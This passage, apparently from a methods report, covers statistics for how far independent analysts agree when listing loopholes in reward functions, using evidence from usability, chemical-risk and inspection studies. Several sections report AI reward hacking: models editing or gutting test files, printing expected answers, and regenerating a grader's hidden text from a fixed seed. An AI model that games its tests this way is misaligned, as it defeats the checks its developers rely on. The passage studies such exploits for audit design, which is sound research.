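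They did have a common list of 29 principles for safe analysis tools, such as keeping a record of every call to a model. They used a keyword search to find which principles each analysis mentioned, then used Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, to measure how well three repeated runs agreed. With the longest set of instructions, the number of unsafe control actions varied by only 2.4% between runs, but kappa was 0.54. With a slightly shorter set, the number varied by 14.6% and kappa was 0.82. Lists of similar length can therefore differ a good deal in content. The runs all used the same pair of models, so different analysts might well agree less.

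A closed list also excludes any finding that isn't on it. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked ChatGPT 78 questions about three versions of a water heater. Each question combined a command, a guide word and a dangerous event. One, for instance, asked whether switching the heater on too early could make the water hotter than 90 °C. They told ChatGPT that there were no other dangerous events because it had suggested some in earlier trials, such as water freezing in the tank. This made the answers easier to assess, but it also excluded the kind of idea that an open search is meant to find. Analysts who fill in a grid should therefore keep a separate list for findings that fit no cell.

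The same study shows why it is worth checking what a published kappa measures. Diemert and Weber report a kappa of 0.89 for their own agreement, after discussion, on whether each word of ChatGPT's answers was useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect. They did not measure whether two analysts would find the same hazards, so the high value is not evidence of agreement in hazard identification.

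### When most answers are "no"

In a fine grid, most cells are empty, and the common coefficients treat empty cells very differently. Cohen's kappa compares agreement with what each analyst's own rate of ticking would produce. Krippendorff's alpha looks at disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the average disagreement between answers to the same case and D_e is the average disagreement between any two answers in the data. Because D_e pools everyone's answers, alpha stays close to Scott's pi, a version of kappa that gives both raters the same average rate of yeses. The user guide for GATE, a program for annotating text, notes that alpha and the pooled kappa differ only slightly when the answers are plain categories.

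Gwet's AC1 comes from dissatisfaction with kappa. If a disease is rare, two doctors can agree on almost every patient and still have a low kappa, which *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls a "highly contradictory result". Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed AC1 as a more stable alternative. It has the same form as kappa but a different expected agreement. For yes-or-no answers, if π is the share of all answers that are yes,

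p_e = 2π(1 − π).

This estimate of chance agreement is highest when half the answers are yes. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that it can't exceed 50%, even if some raters answer at random. In the robot grid it is 21%, compared with 79% for kappa's estimate.

Here is how the coefficients behave on several versions of that grid. A and B tick four cells each throughout.

| Grid | Cells in agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
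|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 cells (no "early", "late", "before" or "after"), two shared ticks | 81% | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 33 cells, two shared ticks | 88% | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| 330 cells, two shared ticks | 99% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| 33 cells, no shared ticks | 76% | −0.14 | −0.12 | 0.69 |

As the grid grows, kappa and alpha approach the Dice coefficient for ticked cells, which is 0.5, while AC1 approaches 1. A researcher could therefore get almost any AC1 by adding guide words that nobody uses. The last row is worse, because A and B found no loopholes in the same place, yet their AC1 is 0.69. On Landis and Koch's popular scale, that falls in the band for "substantial" agreement, 0.61 to 0.80. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* reports that Landis and Koch acknowledged their bands were arbitrary, and according to the radiology review, the scale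 is unsuitable for AC1.

Gwet's measure makes sense when raters have to work to reach a negative judgment. A doctor who clears a patient has made a judgment that another doctor could dispute, so agreement on such judgments deserves credit. An analyst who leaves the "time, reverse" cell blank may have thought hard about it or skipped it. Designers also care much more about the loopholes analysts find than about the cells they leave empty. Kappa's supposed defect is therefore mostly an advantage for grids of loopholes.

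When analysts tick very few cells, moving a single tick can change kappa sharply. If A and B each tick one cell out of 33 and choose the same one, kappa is 1. If B ticks the next cell instead, they still agree on 94% of the cells, but kappa falls to −0.03. With so few ticks, separate agreement figures for ticked and empty cells are more informative. On the original 33-cell grid, the Dice coefficient is 0.50 for ticked cells and 0.93 for empty ones, so a reader can see that nearly all the agreement is about empty cells.

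Alpha has an advantage over kappa in testing a method's reliability. Suppose A ticks ten cells and B ticks only two, both of which A also ticked. Kappa is 0.26 and alpha is 0.20. Kappa is higher because it takes the analysts' different rates of ticking as given, while alpha counts the difference as disagreement. A method that leads one analyst to find five times as many loopholes as another isn't very reliable, so alpha describes it better. Alpha can also be calculated for more than two analysts and when some of them leave cells unanswered.

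### Comparing sets of categories

Some loopholes belong in more than one category. Suppose analysts P and Q label the flaws in four environments with Wang and colleagues' classes:

| Environment | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | V6 | V6 |
| 2 | V6 and V7 | V7 |
| 3 | V2 | V2 |
| 4 | V2 and V8 | V8 |

They agree exactly on two environments, but treating the other two as complete disagreements seems harsh, since both analysts named V7 in one and V8 in the other. Alpha can take this into account because D_o and D_e may be averages of any distance between answers. MASI, which Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, developed for labelling texts, is one such distance:

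distance = 1 − J × M.

J is the Jaccard index of the two sets of labels. M is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has a label the other lacks, and 0 if they share no labels. For environment 2, J is 1/2 and M is 2/3, so the distance is 2/3. Because of M, a set that is only less complete counts as closer than one that conflicts.

For these labels, alpha is 0.46 if only identical sets count as agreement, 0.61 with MASI, and 0.70 with a distance of 1 − J. The researchers should choose the distance, and decide how to treat two empty sets, before they see the labels.

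### Labelling recorded runs

Kappa suits reviews of recorded runs much better, since the runs supply a fixed set of cases. For *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 runs in which a language model attempted programming problems under instructions that encouraged shortcuts. The model might, for example, edit the tests or print the expected answers without solving the problem. An AI judge, GPT-5.4, labelled most of the runs, and a rule labelled the rest. A person who hadn't seen the labels then reviewed 305 of the runs, using a language model to help read the code but making every decision personally.

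The reviewer agreed with the labels on whether a run contained a shortcut in 97.0% of cases (kappa 0.94). Of the nine disagreements, five were about edits to the test file that the reviewer did not count as shortcuts. In two others, the judge was wrong because the program always printed the same answer, which was correct for every input. A second AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with GPT-5.4 on 95.9% of a much larger set of 107,035 runs (kappa 0.90).

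Agreement on the exact category was only 78.5%. Most of the confusion was between printing fixed answers and adding special cases for the visible inputs, or between tampering with the tests and bypassing the evaluation. Even when they could see the run, raters agreed much more often that a model had cheated than on how it had cheated. Two analysts who tick the same cell of a grid have agreed on even less, because neither has a recorded exploit to identify.

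The kappa of 0.94 also depends on the mix of runs. Jiang and colleagues chose the sample so that every category was well represented, and shortcuts made up just over half of it. Among 4,000 runs without instructions that encouraged shortcuts, only 0.9% contained any. If the reviewer disputed the same share of shortcuts and of other runs as in the sample, agreement on those 4,000 would be about 98.5%, but kappa would drop to roughly 0.54. This projection is rough because it rests on only two disputed runs among the 140 without shortcuts. Still, two studies with equally careful reviewers can report very different kappas if their mix of runs differs.

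Even with recorded runs, a "no" is unreliable if nobody has read the run. Jiang and colleagues at first sent the judge only runs that passed the visible tests or changed the test file, and left out very short solutions. They labelled the rest as free of shortcuts. When they checked 1,000 of the unread runs in which the model could edit the tests, they found shortcuts in 104, nearly all of them cases where the model had gutted the test file and written no solution. The judge then read all 4,292 runs of that kind and found shortcuts in 95.5%. Analysts who fill in a grid should likewise mark each cell they have considered, so that the researchers can leave the others out of the count in cell d.

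## How much independent analysts have agreed in practice

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how far several analysts agree when they separately list, in free text, the loopholes in the same reward function. There is therefore no typical figure for reward functions yet, and the available evidence comes from related tasks.

Several projects had part of the design. The five models in BenchGuard's audits returned separate lists for the same tasks, but the published comparison covers only confirmed defects. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) describes an STPA of a reinforcement-learning system that doses insulin. Its three analysts worked together, meeting every two weeks for about six months, so they had no separate lists to compare. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), AI models searched institutional rules for loopholes, and an AI judge matched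 the results with patches that close known loopholes. This measures what share of the known loopholes a search finds, but it doesn't compare one searcher with another.

Most published agreement figures concern recorded runs. For *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, a Claude model and a GPT model judged the same 1,258 runs, and both labelled 681 of them as reward hacking. Rajan had two AI models review the 169 suspicious patches from his audit of training data. The models agreed on whether the patch was a wrong fix in 79% of cases (kappa 0.58). This is only moderate agreement, even though the models were given the suspicious patches and didn't have to find them.

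### Three runs of one attacker

The closest evidence on searching for exploits comes from the same audit. After Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits in 11 of 49 software-repair tasks, Rajan had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, do the search three times with the same prompt. In each run, the model proposed up to three patches per task.

The three runs flagged 28, 29 and 28 tasks as exploitable. Between them they flagged 35 tasks at least once and 29 at least twice, so six tasks were on one list only. The rest of the breakdown follows from the total number of flags, 28 + 29 + 28 = 85. If t tasks were on all three lists, then 29 − t were on exactly two, and

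85 = 6 + 2(29 − t) + 3t = 64 + t,

which gives t = 21.

| Flagged by | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All three runs | 21 |
| Exactly two runs | 8 |
| One run | 6 |
| No run | 14 |

Each of the 21 tasks is shared by three pairs of runs, and each of the eight by one pair. The pairs therefore share 3 × 21 + 8 = 71 tasks in total, or 23.7 on average. The average pair flags 33 distinct tasks, so the overlap is about 72%. (Any-two agreement could be as high as 73%, depending on which pairs share the eight tasks.)

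The three totals were similar, but two runs typically disagreed about nine tasks. Because the 49 tasks were fixed in advance, we can also allow for chance. Two runs that each picked 28 tasks at random would overlap by about 40%, and kappa for the three runs is about 0.61. Some of the disagreement may be technical, since between 7 and 21 patches per run returned no test result.

The 72% probably overstates how much different analysts would agree when auditing a reward function. The three runs used one model and one prompt. Sonnet 4, with the same prompt, flagged only 11 tasks, so its overlap with a Sonnet 5.5 list of 28 could not exceed 11/28, or 39%. The prompt also included the first 30 lines of the reference fix. When Rajan removed them, three further runs flagged 14, 18 and 15 tasks, so the totals were lower and varied more. An analyst who examines a new reward function often has no reference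 solution.

Analysts can also agree more easily that a task has a loophole than on which loophole it has, because one task can have several. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which three models tried to cheat on 1,860 tasks and succeeded on 409. Models could cheat on one of those tasks by using fake software packages, fake processes or fake program files.

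Rajan's list of exploits shows why it would be hard to convert his figures into a measure of agreement about loopholes. One task required a function that returns the contents of a binary data object. Sonnet 4 wrote one patch that always returned the word "memoryview", which the test happened to use, and another that worked for ordinary text but failed on other binary data. The patches could count as one loophole, because a new test with non-text data would reject both, or as two, because a new test with a different word would reject only the first.

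### Usability evaluators

Usability research has the longest record of measuring agreement between analysts. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998) report that 46% of the 93 problems were on only one of the four evaluators' lists, and 20% were on all four.

Sauro later collected 33 figures for any-two agreement, which range from 4% to 75% with a median of 27%. The lowest comes from an exercise in which four teams tested a desktop calendar using whatever methods they liked. They reported 162 problems, but all four teams reported only one of them. An earlier review of 11 studies had found a range of 5% to 65%.

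Agreement is higher when all the evaluators work from the same material. Sauro reports a median of 59% for studies in which they all watched the same sessions. His table marks ten of its 33 figures as coming from such studies, but the median of those ten is 50.5%. It is 59% if the two figures from Capra's study, 37% for practitioners and 37% for students, are counted as one. The other 23 figures have a median of 17%. The gap between the two sets of studies is large, though they also differ in other ways.

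Agreement among analysts of a reward function may not be nearer 50% than 17%, even though they would normally all read the same code. An evaluator who watches a recording sees a user get stuck, while an analyst who reads a reward function has to imagine what a system might do. A better comparison is heuristic evaluation, in which an expert studies an interface for likely problems without watching anyone use it. Sauro's table has two figures labelled as heuristic evaluation, 7.2% and 10.5%.

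The 10.5% comes from an exercise that Lauesen and Musgrove (2005) analysed in detail in *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces versus Usability Testing*. Seventeen expert teams examined a New York hotel's booking website, eight by heuristic evaluation and nine by user testing. Musgrove merged about 600 entries into 145 distinct problems. None was on all 17 lists, and 54 were on only one. The organisers had told teams to report at most 50 problems. Six teams reported exactly 50 and one reported 49, so some of them probably left out problems they had noticed.

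Two teams can easily spend their time on different pages of a website. The cleaning robot's reward function has only three terms, so agreement on it ought to be higher, although a large training environment with its own file system and grading script is closer in size to the website. Disputes over whether two problems are the same add further doubt, because Sauro says only one of the studies he reviewed explained how the researchers decided this.

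### Seven teams and an ammonia plant

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) summarises a similar exercise in industrial risk analysis. In the ASSURANCE project, seven European organisations separately analysed the risks of a real ammonia store. They received the same documents, visited the site together and saw the answers to one another's questions. Each then used its usual methods. Some teams worked through possible deviations with HAZOP or similar techniques, one reasoned backwards from accidents to their causes, and others used checklists of possible leaks.

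Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that the teams' scenarios differed substantially in detail but that every team identified the most important events. *Analyse des risques et prévention des accidents majeurs (DRA-007)* (Hourtolou, 2002) lists 17 accident scenarios for two parts of the plant, the refrigerated tank and the ship terminal, and marks which teams kept each one for detailed calculation. All seven teams kept a rupture of the main pipe out of the tank and a rupture of the pipe from the terminal. Only two kept a leak, small or large, from the tank's inner wall. Summed over all 21 pairs of teams, the scenarios that both teams kept were roughly 45% of those that either kept.

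The teams had already screened these lists, and Hourtolou attributes most of the differences to their screening criteria. One team discarded any leak slower than 4 kilograms per second, and another discarded accidents whose effects would stay inside the site. Two teams could therefore have thought of the same small leak and still submitted different lists. A study of reward functions should collect each analyst's list before the analyst drops anything as trivial or unlikely.

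Teams that chose the same scenario could still disagree about how likely it was. For a break at the arm that unloads trucks, the highest frequency estimate was about 14,000 times the lowest. The teams also described likelihood differently, and what one called "probable" another called "very improbable". They agreed more closely on rankings, and all six teams that calculated frequencies put the catastrophic rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely accidents. If the same holds for loopholes, it would be safer to ask analysts which of two exploits a system is more likely to learn than to ask for the probability of each.

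The agreement on the most important events is encouraging, but it may not carry over to reward specification failures. Chemical engineers have decades of accident records and official guides that name the ruptures to consider, and there is nothing comparable for a new training environment. Lauridsen and colleagues also warn that, although the teams found similar worst cases for calculating the risk to neighbours, it would be misleading to assume the same for accident prevention, because the methods differ greatly in the hazards they can identify. This warning applies to designers who want to close loopholes, since they are also trying to prevent failures.

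### Requirements with planted faults

In all these exercises, nobody knew how many real problems there were. Software researchers avoided this problem by planting faults in requirements documents, which describe what a planned program must do. In *N-Fold inspection*, several independent teams inspect the same document and combine their results. In *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents*, Schneider, Tsai and Martin (1992) gave nine teams a document with a known number of faults and confirmed earlier findings that a single inspection detects few of them.

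In *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method*, Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi compared that experiment with six of their own. Each team consisted of three computing students.

| Document | Students | One team finds | Several teams together find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway control | Final year | 35.1% | 77.8% (nine teams) |
| Costume shop | Final year | 38.9% | 83.3% (seven teams) |
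| Missile launcher | Final year | 36.0% | 76.4% (eight teams) |
| Missile launcher | First year | 20.1% | 58.8% (seven teams) |
| Costume shop | First year | 22.9% | 62.1% (eight teams) |

The teams found few faults, and their lists differed. In one experiment, seven teams looked for 18 faults in the two-page costume-shop document. Every team missed the same three faults, and no fault was on all seven lists. Lack of time doesn't seem to explain this, because teams with 40 minutes did about as well as teams with 20.

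Planting faults is an attractive method for research on reward functions, since loopholes are just as easy to plant. But Kantorowitz and colleagues counted only the faults they had planted. They left out false positives and genuine faults that nobody had planted, both of which would probably have made the teams' full lists look less alike. Planted faults also have to resemble natural ones, and a loophole that a researcher can think of and insert may be easy for other people to think of too.

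### Severe problems

Designers would worry less about disagreement if analysts at least agreed about dangerous loopholes. At first sight, usability evaluators agree more about serious problems. In *What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014), 19 experienced professionals analysed recorded usability test sessions. Nine analysed moderated sessions and ten analysed unmoderated ones. On average, each professional reported 33% of all the problems their group found in the moderated sessions, and 32% in the unmoderated sessions. For serious problems, the shares were 50% and 40%.

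Part of this increase may come from how Hertzum and colleagues defined a serious problem. They counted a problem as serious if at least one participant had rated it critical or serious, so a problem reported by more people had more chances to qualify. Suppose that nine people look for problems, and that half of the problems are each found by one person and the other half by five. Each person then finds 33% of the problems on average. If every report has a 20% chance of a serious rating, a problem found by one person has a 20% chance of counting as serious, and a problem found by five has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵). The average share found rises to 45% among "serious" problems, even though severity had no effect on what anyone noticed.

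The ratings in that study were noisy enough for this to matter. Of the problems that more than one participant reported, 24% in the first group and 30% in the second were rated critical by one participant and minor by another. Lauesen and Musgrove found the same kind of conflict. Ten of the hotel teams noticed that customers couldn't easily compare the promotional price with the normal one, but their ratings of the problem ranged from minor to serious. Of the 49 problems that at least one team rated as making users fail at their task, many got that rating from only one team.

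Jacobsen and colleagues asked each of their four evaluators to choose the ten most severe problems from the complete set of 93. No problem was on all four lists. Eleven were on more than one, including four that only one or two evaluators had originally detected. Evaluators can apparently overlook a problem and still recognise it as severe once they read someone else's description. An analyst's failure to list a loophole in a reward function is therefore weak evidence that she considers it harmless.

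### Experienced analysts

Experience raises the number of problems people find more reliably than it raises agreement. Sauro's table includes a study by Connell and Hammond in which any-two agreement was 5% among human–computer interaction researchers and 9% among undergraduates. In Capra's study, practitioners and students both had 37% agreement. In Nielsen and Molich's work, agreement was 45% among computer professionals and 26% among students, but the two groups examined different systems.

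The experiments with planted faults help explain why more skill need not bring more agreement. Kantorowitz and colleagues fitted a simple model to them. A single team has a 90% chance of finding the easiest fault, and the chance falls in a straight line to zero as the faults get harder. Only a share F of the faults can be found at all. F is about 0.8 for final-year students and 0.6 for first-year students. The rest is arithmetic:

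- One team finds 0.45F of all the faults on average.
- Two independent teams both find 0.27F, the average of the squared probabilities.
- At least one of the two finds 0.45F + 0.45F − 0.27F = 0.63F.

Agreement between two teams is then about 0.27F / 0.63F, or 43%. Because F cancels out, the model gives the same figure for both years, even though the older students find a third more faults. The model leaves out differences in ability between real teams of the same year, so actual agreement may be somewhat lower.

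A difference in skill between two analysts reduces agreement more, as the comparison of Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 5.5 shows. Researchers who test a method should therefore report agreement separately for analysts of similar ability. Otherwise, readers may blame the method for disagreement caused by a difference in skill.

### Structured methods

Structured methods are meant to make the search depend less on who is searching. Diemert and Weber suggest that their version of STPA should achieve this because it prescribes steps for drawing the control diagram and a minimum set of questions. But they base this on their experience of using it and did not test it with independent analysts. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) offers eight sanity checks that would suit such a test on reward functions. One is whether people and the reward function would rank two journeys in the same order.

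Elsewhere, structured methods have not reliably led to high agreement. The findings of the two hospital teams that followed the same FMEA procedure had a Jaccard index of about 20%. The earlier review of 11 usability studies covered heuristic evaluation, think-aloud user testing, and cognitive walkthrough, which is a strict step-by-step procedure. None consistently produced more agreement than the others.

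In the hotel exercise, the eight teams that used heuristic evaluation reported 34 problems that no testing team reported, and the nine testing teams reported 39 that no heuristic evaluation team did. These counts don't by themselves show that the methods find different problems, because 54 of the 73 problems were reported by only one team, and any such problem automatically counts as unique to that team's method. Lauesen and Musgrove calculated how the problems would have split if the method had made no difference, and found no significant departure from that split. A researcher who compares guide words with a checklist should make the same calculation before concluding that either method finds loopholes the other misses.

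A structured method can also work well by reducing overlap between analysts. *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* reports an experiment with 48 graduate students in teams of three. Some searched freely or with a checklist, while others followed scenarios that assigned each team member a different class of fault. The scenario teams detected more faults. Their members' individual lists should have overlapped little by design, so low agreement within such a team would not mean the method had failed.

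The most rigid procedure in Rajan's audit involved no judgement during the search. For 40 scientific tasks, a program damaged the reference answers in fixed ways, such as scaling the numbers or shuffling the rows, and checked whether the grader still accepted them. It exposed five faulty graders. One gave full reward to a table in which every location had been replaced by "not a number", because it checked only the number of rows and the smallest value. Sonnet 5.5's single attempts at cheating exploited none of the five, and an AI agent with an hour per task exploited none of the four it finished. However, an attack on the same set of tasks had found a program that earned the reward by regenerating the grader's hidden text from a fixed random seed. Damaging the reference answers could not have revealed this exploit, because the program's output was correct. Two people who ran the damage test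 would therefore produce almost identical lists of faulty graders, but both would miss the exploit.

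## Estimating coverage from overlap

When analysts search independently, the overlap between the loopholes they find suggests how many they all missed. There are probably few left if they found mostly the same ones and many if they found mostly different ones, but agreement doesn't prove that they found everything.

### The basic model

Suppose a reward function has N real loopholes, each analyst has the same chance p of finding each one, and no finding affects any other. Then:

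- An analyst lists Np loopholes on average, so p is also the average coverage of one list.
- Two analysts share Np² loopholes on average.
- Their Dice coefficient is about 2Np² / 2Np = p.
- Their Jaccard index is about Np² / (2Np − Np²) = p / (2 − p).
- All k analysts miss a given loophole with probability (1 − p)^k, so together they cover 1 − (1 − p)^k of the total.

N cancels out of both overlap measures, so researchers can estimate coverage without knowing how many loopholes exist.

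| Dice (= p) | Jaccard | Covered by two analysts | Covered by five | Analysts needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 19% | 41% | 22 |
| 0.20 | 0.11 | 36% | 67% | 11 |
| 0.34 | 0.20 | 56% | 87% | 6 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 75% | 97% | 4 |
| 0.70 | 0.54 | 91% | 99.8% | 2 |

The third row fits the two hospital teams, which each listed 50 failures and had 17 in common. According to the model, each team found 34% of the possible failures, which puts the total at 50 / 0.34 = 147. The two teams together found 83 of these, or 56%. Finding 90% would take six teams.

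Usability researchers use the same formula to decide how many people to test. If p is about 0.3, five users find roughly 80% of the problems, which Law and Hvannberg call the "magic five" proposition. They object that some problems are easier to find than others and that a user's tasks aren't independent.

The estimate also depends on where p comes from. If p is the three English-speaking users' detection rate of 40%, the formula gives a joint coverage of 78% of all problems. They actually found 21, or 24% of the 88 problems that the 17 users found between them. Their any-two agreement of 9% corresponds to a Dice coefficient of about 0.17. Using that as p gives a joint coverage of 42%, which is still too high but much closer.

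### Lincoln–Petersen and Chao's lower bound

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. They catch 50 fish, mark them, put them back, and later catch another 50. If 17 of the second catch are marked, the first catch was probably about 17/50 of the lake's fish. With n₁ and n₂ for the two catches and m for the fish in both, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is

N = n₁n₂ / m.

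The total number of loopholes can be estimated by multiplying the lengths of the two analysts' lists and dividing by the number of findings they share. Kappa is always zero when calculated with this total. The estimate works even if one analyst is better than the other. Suppose there are 100 loopholes, and P finds 60% and Q finds 20%. If they find loopholes independently, they share 12 on average, and 60 × 20 / 12 gives the correct total of 100. Their Dice coefficient is only 0.30, although their average coverage is 40%, so the formula is a safer way to estimate coverage than Dice when the lists differ in length.

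With few shared findings the estimate is unstable, and with none it requires division by zero. Chapman's version avoids this by adding one to each count:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1.

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated code inspections under 48 combinations of inspector ability and defect difficulty. They compared six estimators and judged Chapman's the best for deciding whether to inspect the code again.

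The robot lists have five and four loopholes, with three in common, so Chapman's formula estimates a total of 6.5. A and B found six between them, so they seem to have missed at most one. But if a matcher rejects one of the three matches, the estimate rises to 9 and the number found to seven, which leaves two missing. For the hospital teams, the formula estimates a total of 143.5 failures, with a standard error of about 21. Even if every assumption of the model holds, the 95% interval for the total runs from about 101 to 186, so the two teams may have found anywhere from 45% to 82% of the failures.

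With more than two analysts, researchers can use Chao's lower bound. Let U be the number of distinct loopholes found by k analysts, Q₁ the number that exactly one analyst found, and Q₂ the number that exactly two found. The estimated total is at least

U + ((k − 1) / k) × Q₁² / (2Q₂).

*Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) explains the reasoning with counts of animal species. If every species is equally easy to detect, the number found once and the number found twice determine how many nobody found. If some species are harder to detect than others, the number nobody found must be larger than this, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The formula therefore gives a minimum, subject to sampling error.

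The hospital teams had 66 failures on only one list and 17 on both, so the bound is 83 + ½ × 66² / 34 = 147. This equals the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, as it always does when the two lists are the same length. The estimate is therefore a lower bound on the total if some failures were harder to find than others and the teams were otherwise independent.

The bound can also show that a curve overestimates coverage even when it fits the data well. Law and Hvannberg's 17 users each found 14% of the 88 problems on average, and the curve 1 − (1 − 0.14)^n closely matched the growth of the pooled list as they added users. At 17 users, the curve predicts coverage of 92%. But 41 of the problems occurred with only one user and 21 with only two, so Chao's bound puts the total at 126 or more and coverage at 70% or less. The close fit reflects how quickly users found those 88 problems and gives no information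 about the problems they all missed.

### Hard loopholes

Suppose half of all loopholes are easy to find and half are hard, and each analyst has a 60% chance of finding each easy one and an 8% chance of finding each hard one. Their average coverage is 34%. Out of 200 loopholes, two analysts each find 60 easy ones and 8 hard ones on average, with 36 easy ones and 0.64 hard ones in common. Their Dice coefficient is 36.64 / 68, or 0.54, which overstates each analyst's coverage by 20 percentage points. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is 68² / 36.64, or about 126, which is 37% too low.

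The estimates also mislead anyone deciding how many analysts to hire. With a p of 0.54, the basic model predicts that three analysts will cover 90% of the loopholes. In this example it would take 20, because most of the hard loopholes remain after the easy ones are gone. In general, if the analysts search independently and each loophole has its own chance of being found,

estimated total / true total = (average chance)² / average of the squared chances.

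The ratio is 1 when all the chances are equal and falls as they spread out.

Loopholes that no analyst would ever find are the extreme case. In the model that Kantorowitz and colleagues fitted to their requirements inspections, two teams of final-year students would have a Dice coefficient of 0.60, although each team would cover only 36% of the faults. Two first-year teams, for whom more of the faults are impossible to find, would have the same Dice coefficient, but each would cover only 27%.

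*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested such estimates on requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects. Software professionals at NASA, working separately, had inspected each document. The researchers formed every possible team of a given size from these inspectors and compared each team's estimates with the known number of defects.

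The estimates were generally too low. No estimator was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors, because each was either typically off by more than 20% or occasionally far too high. The jackknife, which allows for unequal difficulty, was typically 27% too low with three inspectors. It became usable with four or more, and Briand and colleagues recommend it. Chao's estimators had smaller typical errors but sometimes gave extreme overestimates.

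The conditions were also easier than in an audit of a reward function. The researchers knew the defects in advance, so they had no false positives to deal with, and two people had already merged duplicate descriptions.

### False positives and matching errors

Ecologists who identify animals from genetic samples sometimes misread a sample and record an animal that does not exist. The nonexistent animal adds to the count but never turns up again, so the population appears larger than it is. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, compare these "ghosts" to false matches in a text search.

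Their own problem was to count how often parts of a very large computer-checked proof use one another. They had a complete index of the uses, so they could treat it as one list and the results of a text search as the other. If the first list is complete and correct, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate equals the true total divided by the second list's validity, the share of its entries that are real. In a search where 81.8% of the results were real, the estimate was 1.22 times the true total. The share of real uses that the search found does not affect this factor.

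When both lists contain unshared false positives, each list inflates the estimate by a factor, and the two factors multiply. Suppose that 15 of the 33 unshared failures on each hospital team's list could not happen. Removing them leaves two lists of 35, and the estimate falls from 147 to 35 × 35 / 17 = 72. The teams would then have found 74% of the real failures instead of 56%. False positives that appear on both lists lower the estimate, because they add to the overlap. If five of the 17 shared failures were false positives, removing only those five would raise the estimate from 147 to 169.

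Matching errors have similar effects:

| Correction to the hospital lists | List lengths | Shared | Estimated total | Found by either team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50, 50 | 17 | 147 | 56% |
| Remove 15 unreal entries unique to each list | 35, 35 | 17 | 72 | 74% |
| Remove five unreal entries on both lists | 45, 45 | 12 | 169 | 46% |
| Add ten matches that the matcher missed | 50, 50 | 27 | 93 | 79% |
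| Reject five false matches | 50, 50 | 12 | 208 | 42% |

A strict matcher therefore makes an audit look less complete than it is, and a lenient one makes it look more complete. Researchers should first check which findings are real, then calculate the estimate separately for each matcher and matching rule.

An analyst cannot detect these errors from the estimate alone. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) simulated losing records from several logs of an AI agent's actions, where he knew the true number of actions. In one environment, 95% intervals contained the true number 95% of the time when he matched records by an exact identifier, but only 40% when he matched them by what the action did. Descriptions of loopholes have no exact identifiers. Theodoro notes that another researcher has used overlap to estimate how complete a language model's security audit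 is, so these problems now extend beyond ecology and software inspection.

### Similar and complementary analysts

Unequal difficulty distorts the estimate most when the same loopholes are hard for every analyst. But analysts can also have different strengths. In the earlier example, each analyst had a 60% chance of finding each loophole in one half and an 8% chance of finding each one in the other. If the second analyst is instead good at the half that the first finds hard, each still covers 34% of the loopholes.

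| 100 real loopholes | Dice | Estimated total | Covered by the two analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every loophole is equally easy | 0.34 | 100 | 56% |
| Both analysts find the same half easy | 0.54 | 63 | 50% |
| Each finds a different half easy | 0.14 | 241 | 63% |

When all the lists are the same length, the pair of analysts with the least overlap covers the most loopholes, because each shared loophole takes a place that another could have filled. But the low overlap also suggests that this pair has missed the most.

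If the analysts' expertise doesn't overlap at all, the estimate is far too high. Suppose a reward function has ten loopholes, five in its sensors and five in its code. An engineer finds the sensor loopholes and a programmer finds the code loopholes. Their lists have no overlap and together contain every loophole, but Chapman's formula gives a total of 35. Takamatsu and colleagues mention a case from an earlier study, in which two programs searched mathematics textbooks for citations, one by label and the other by name. An author needs to cite a theorem in only one of these ways, so the overlap was small and the estimated total was too high.

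Analysts who think alike cause the opposite error, an underestimate of the total. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict patients' outcomes, and had a language model look for the flaws by querying the models. The language model audited each one three times. All three runs found the flaw in 23 of the models and missed it in the other, where the planted error had the smallest effect of its kind. Any two runs give a Lincoln–Petersen total of 23 × 23 / 23 = 23, which implies that they missed nothing, and the missed flaw is known only because it was planted.

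For the same reason, repeated runs of one AI model measure coverage only of the failures that model tends to find. Three runs of Sonnet 5.5 on Rajan's software-repair tasks flagged 35 tasks as exploitable, six of them in only one run and eight in two. Chao's bound is 36.5, so more runs with the same prompt might add only one or two tasks. A different model or a person could still find exploits in the 14 tasks that no run flagged.

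### Five models and 24 known issues

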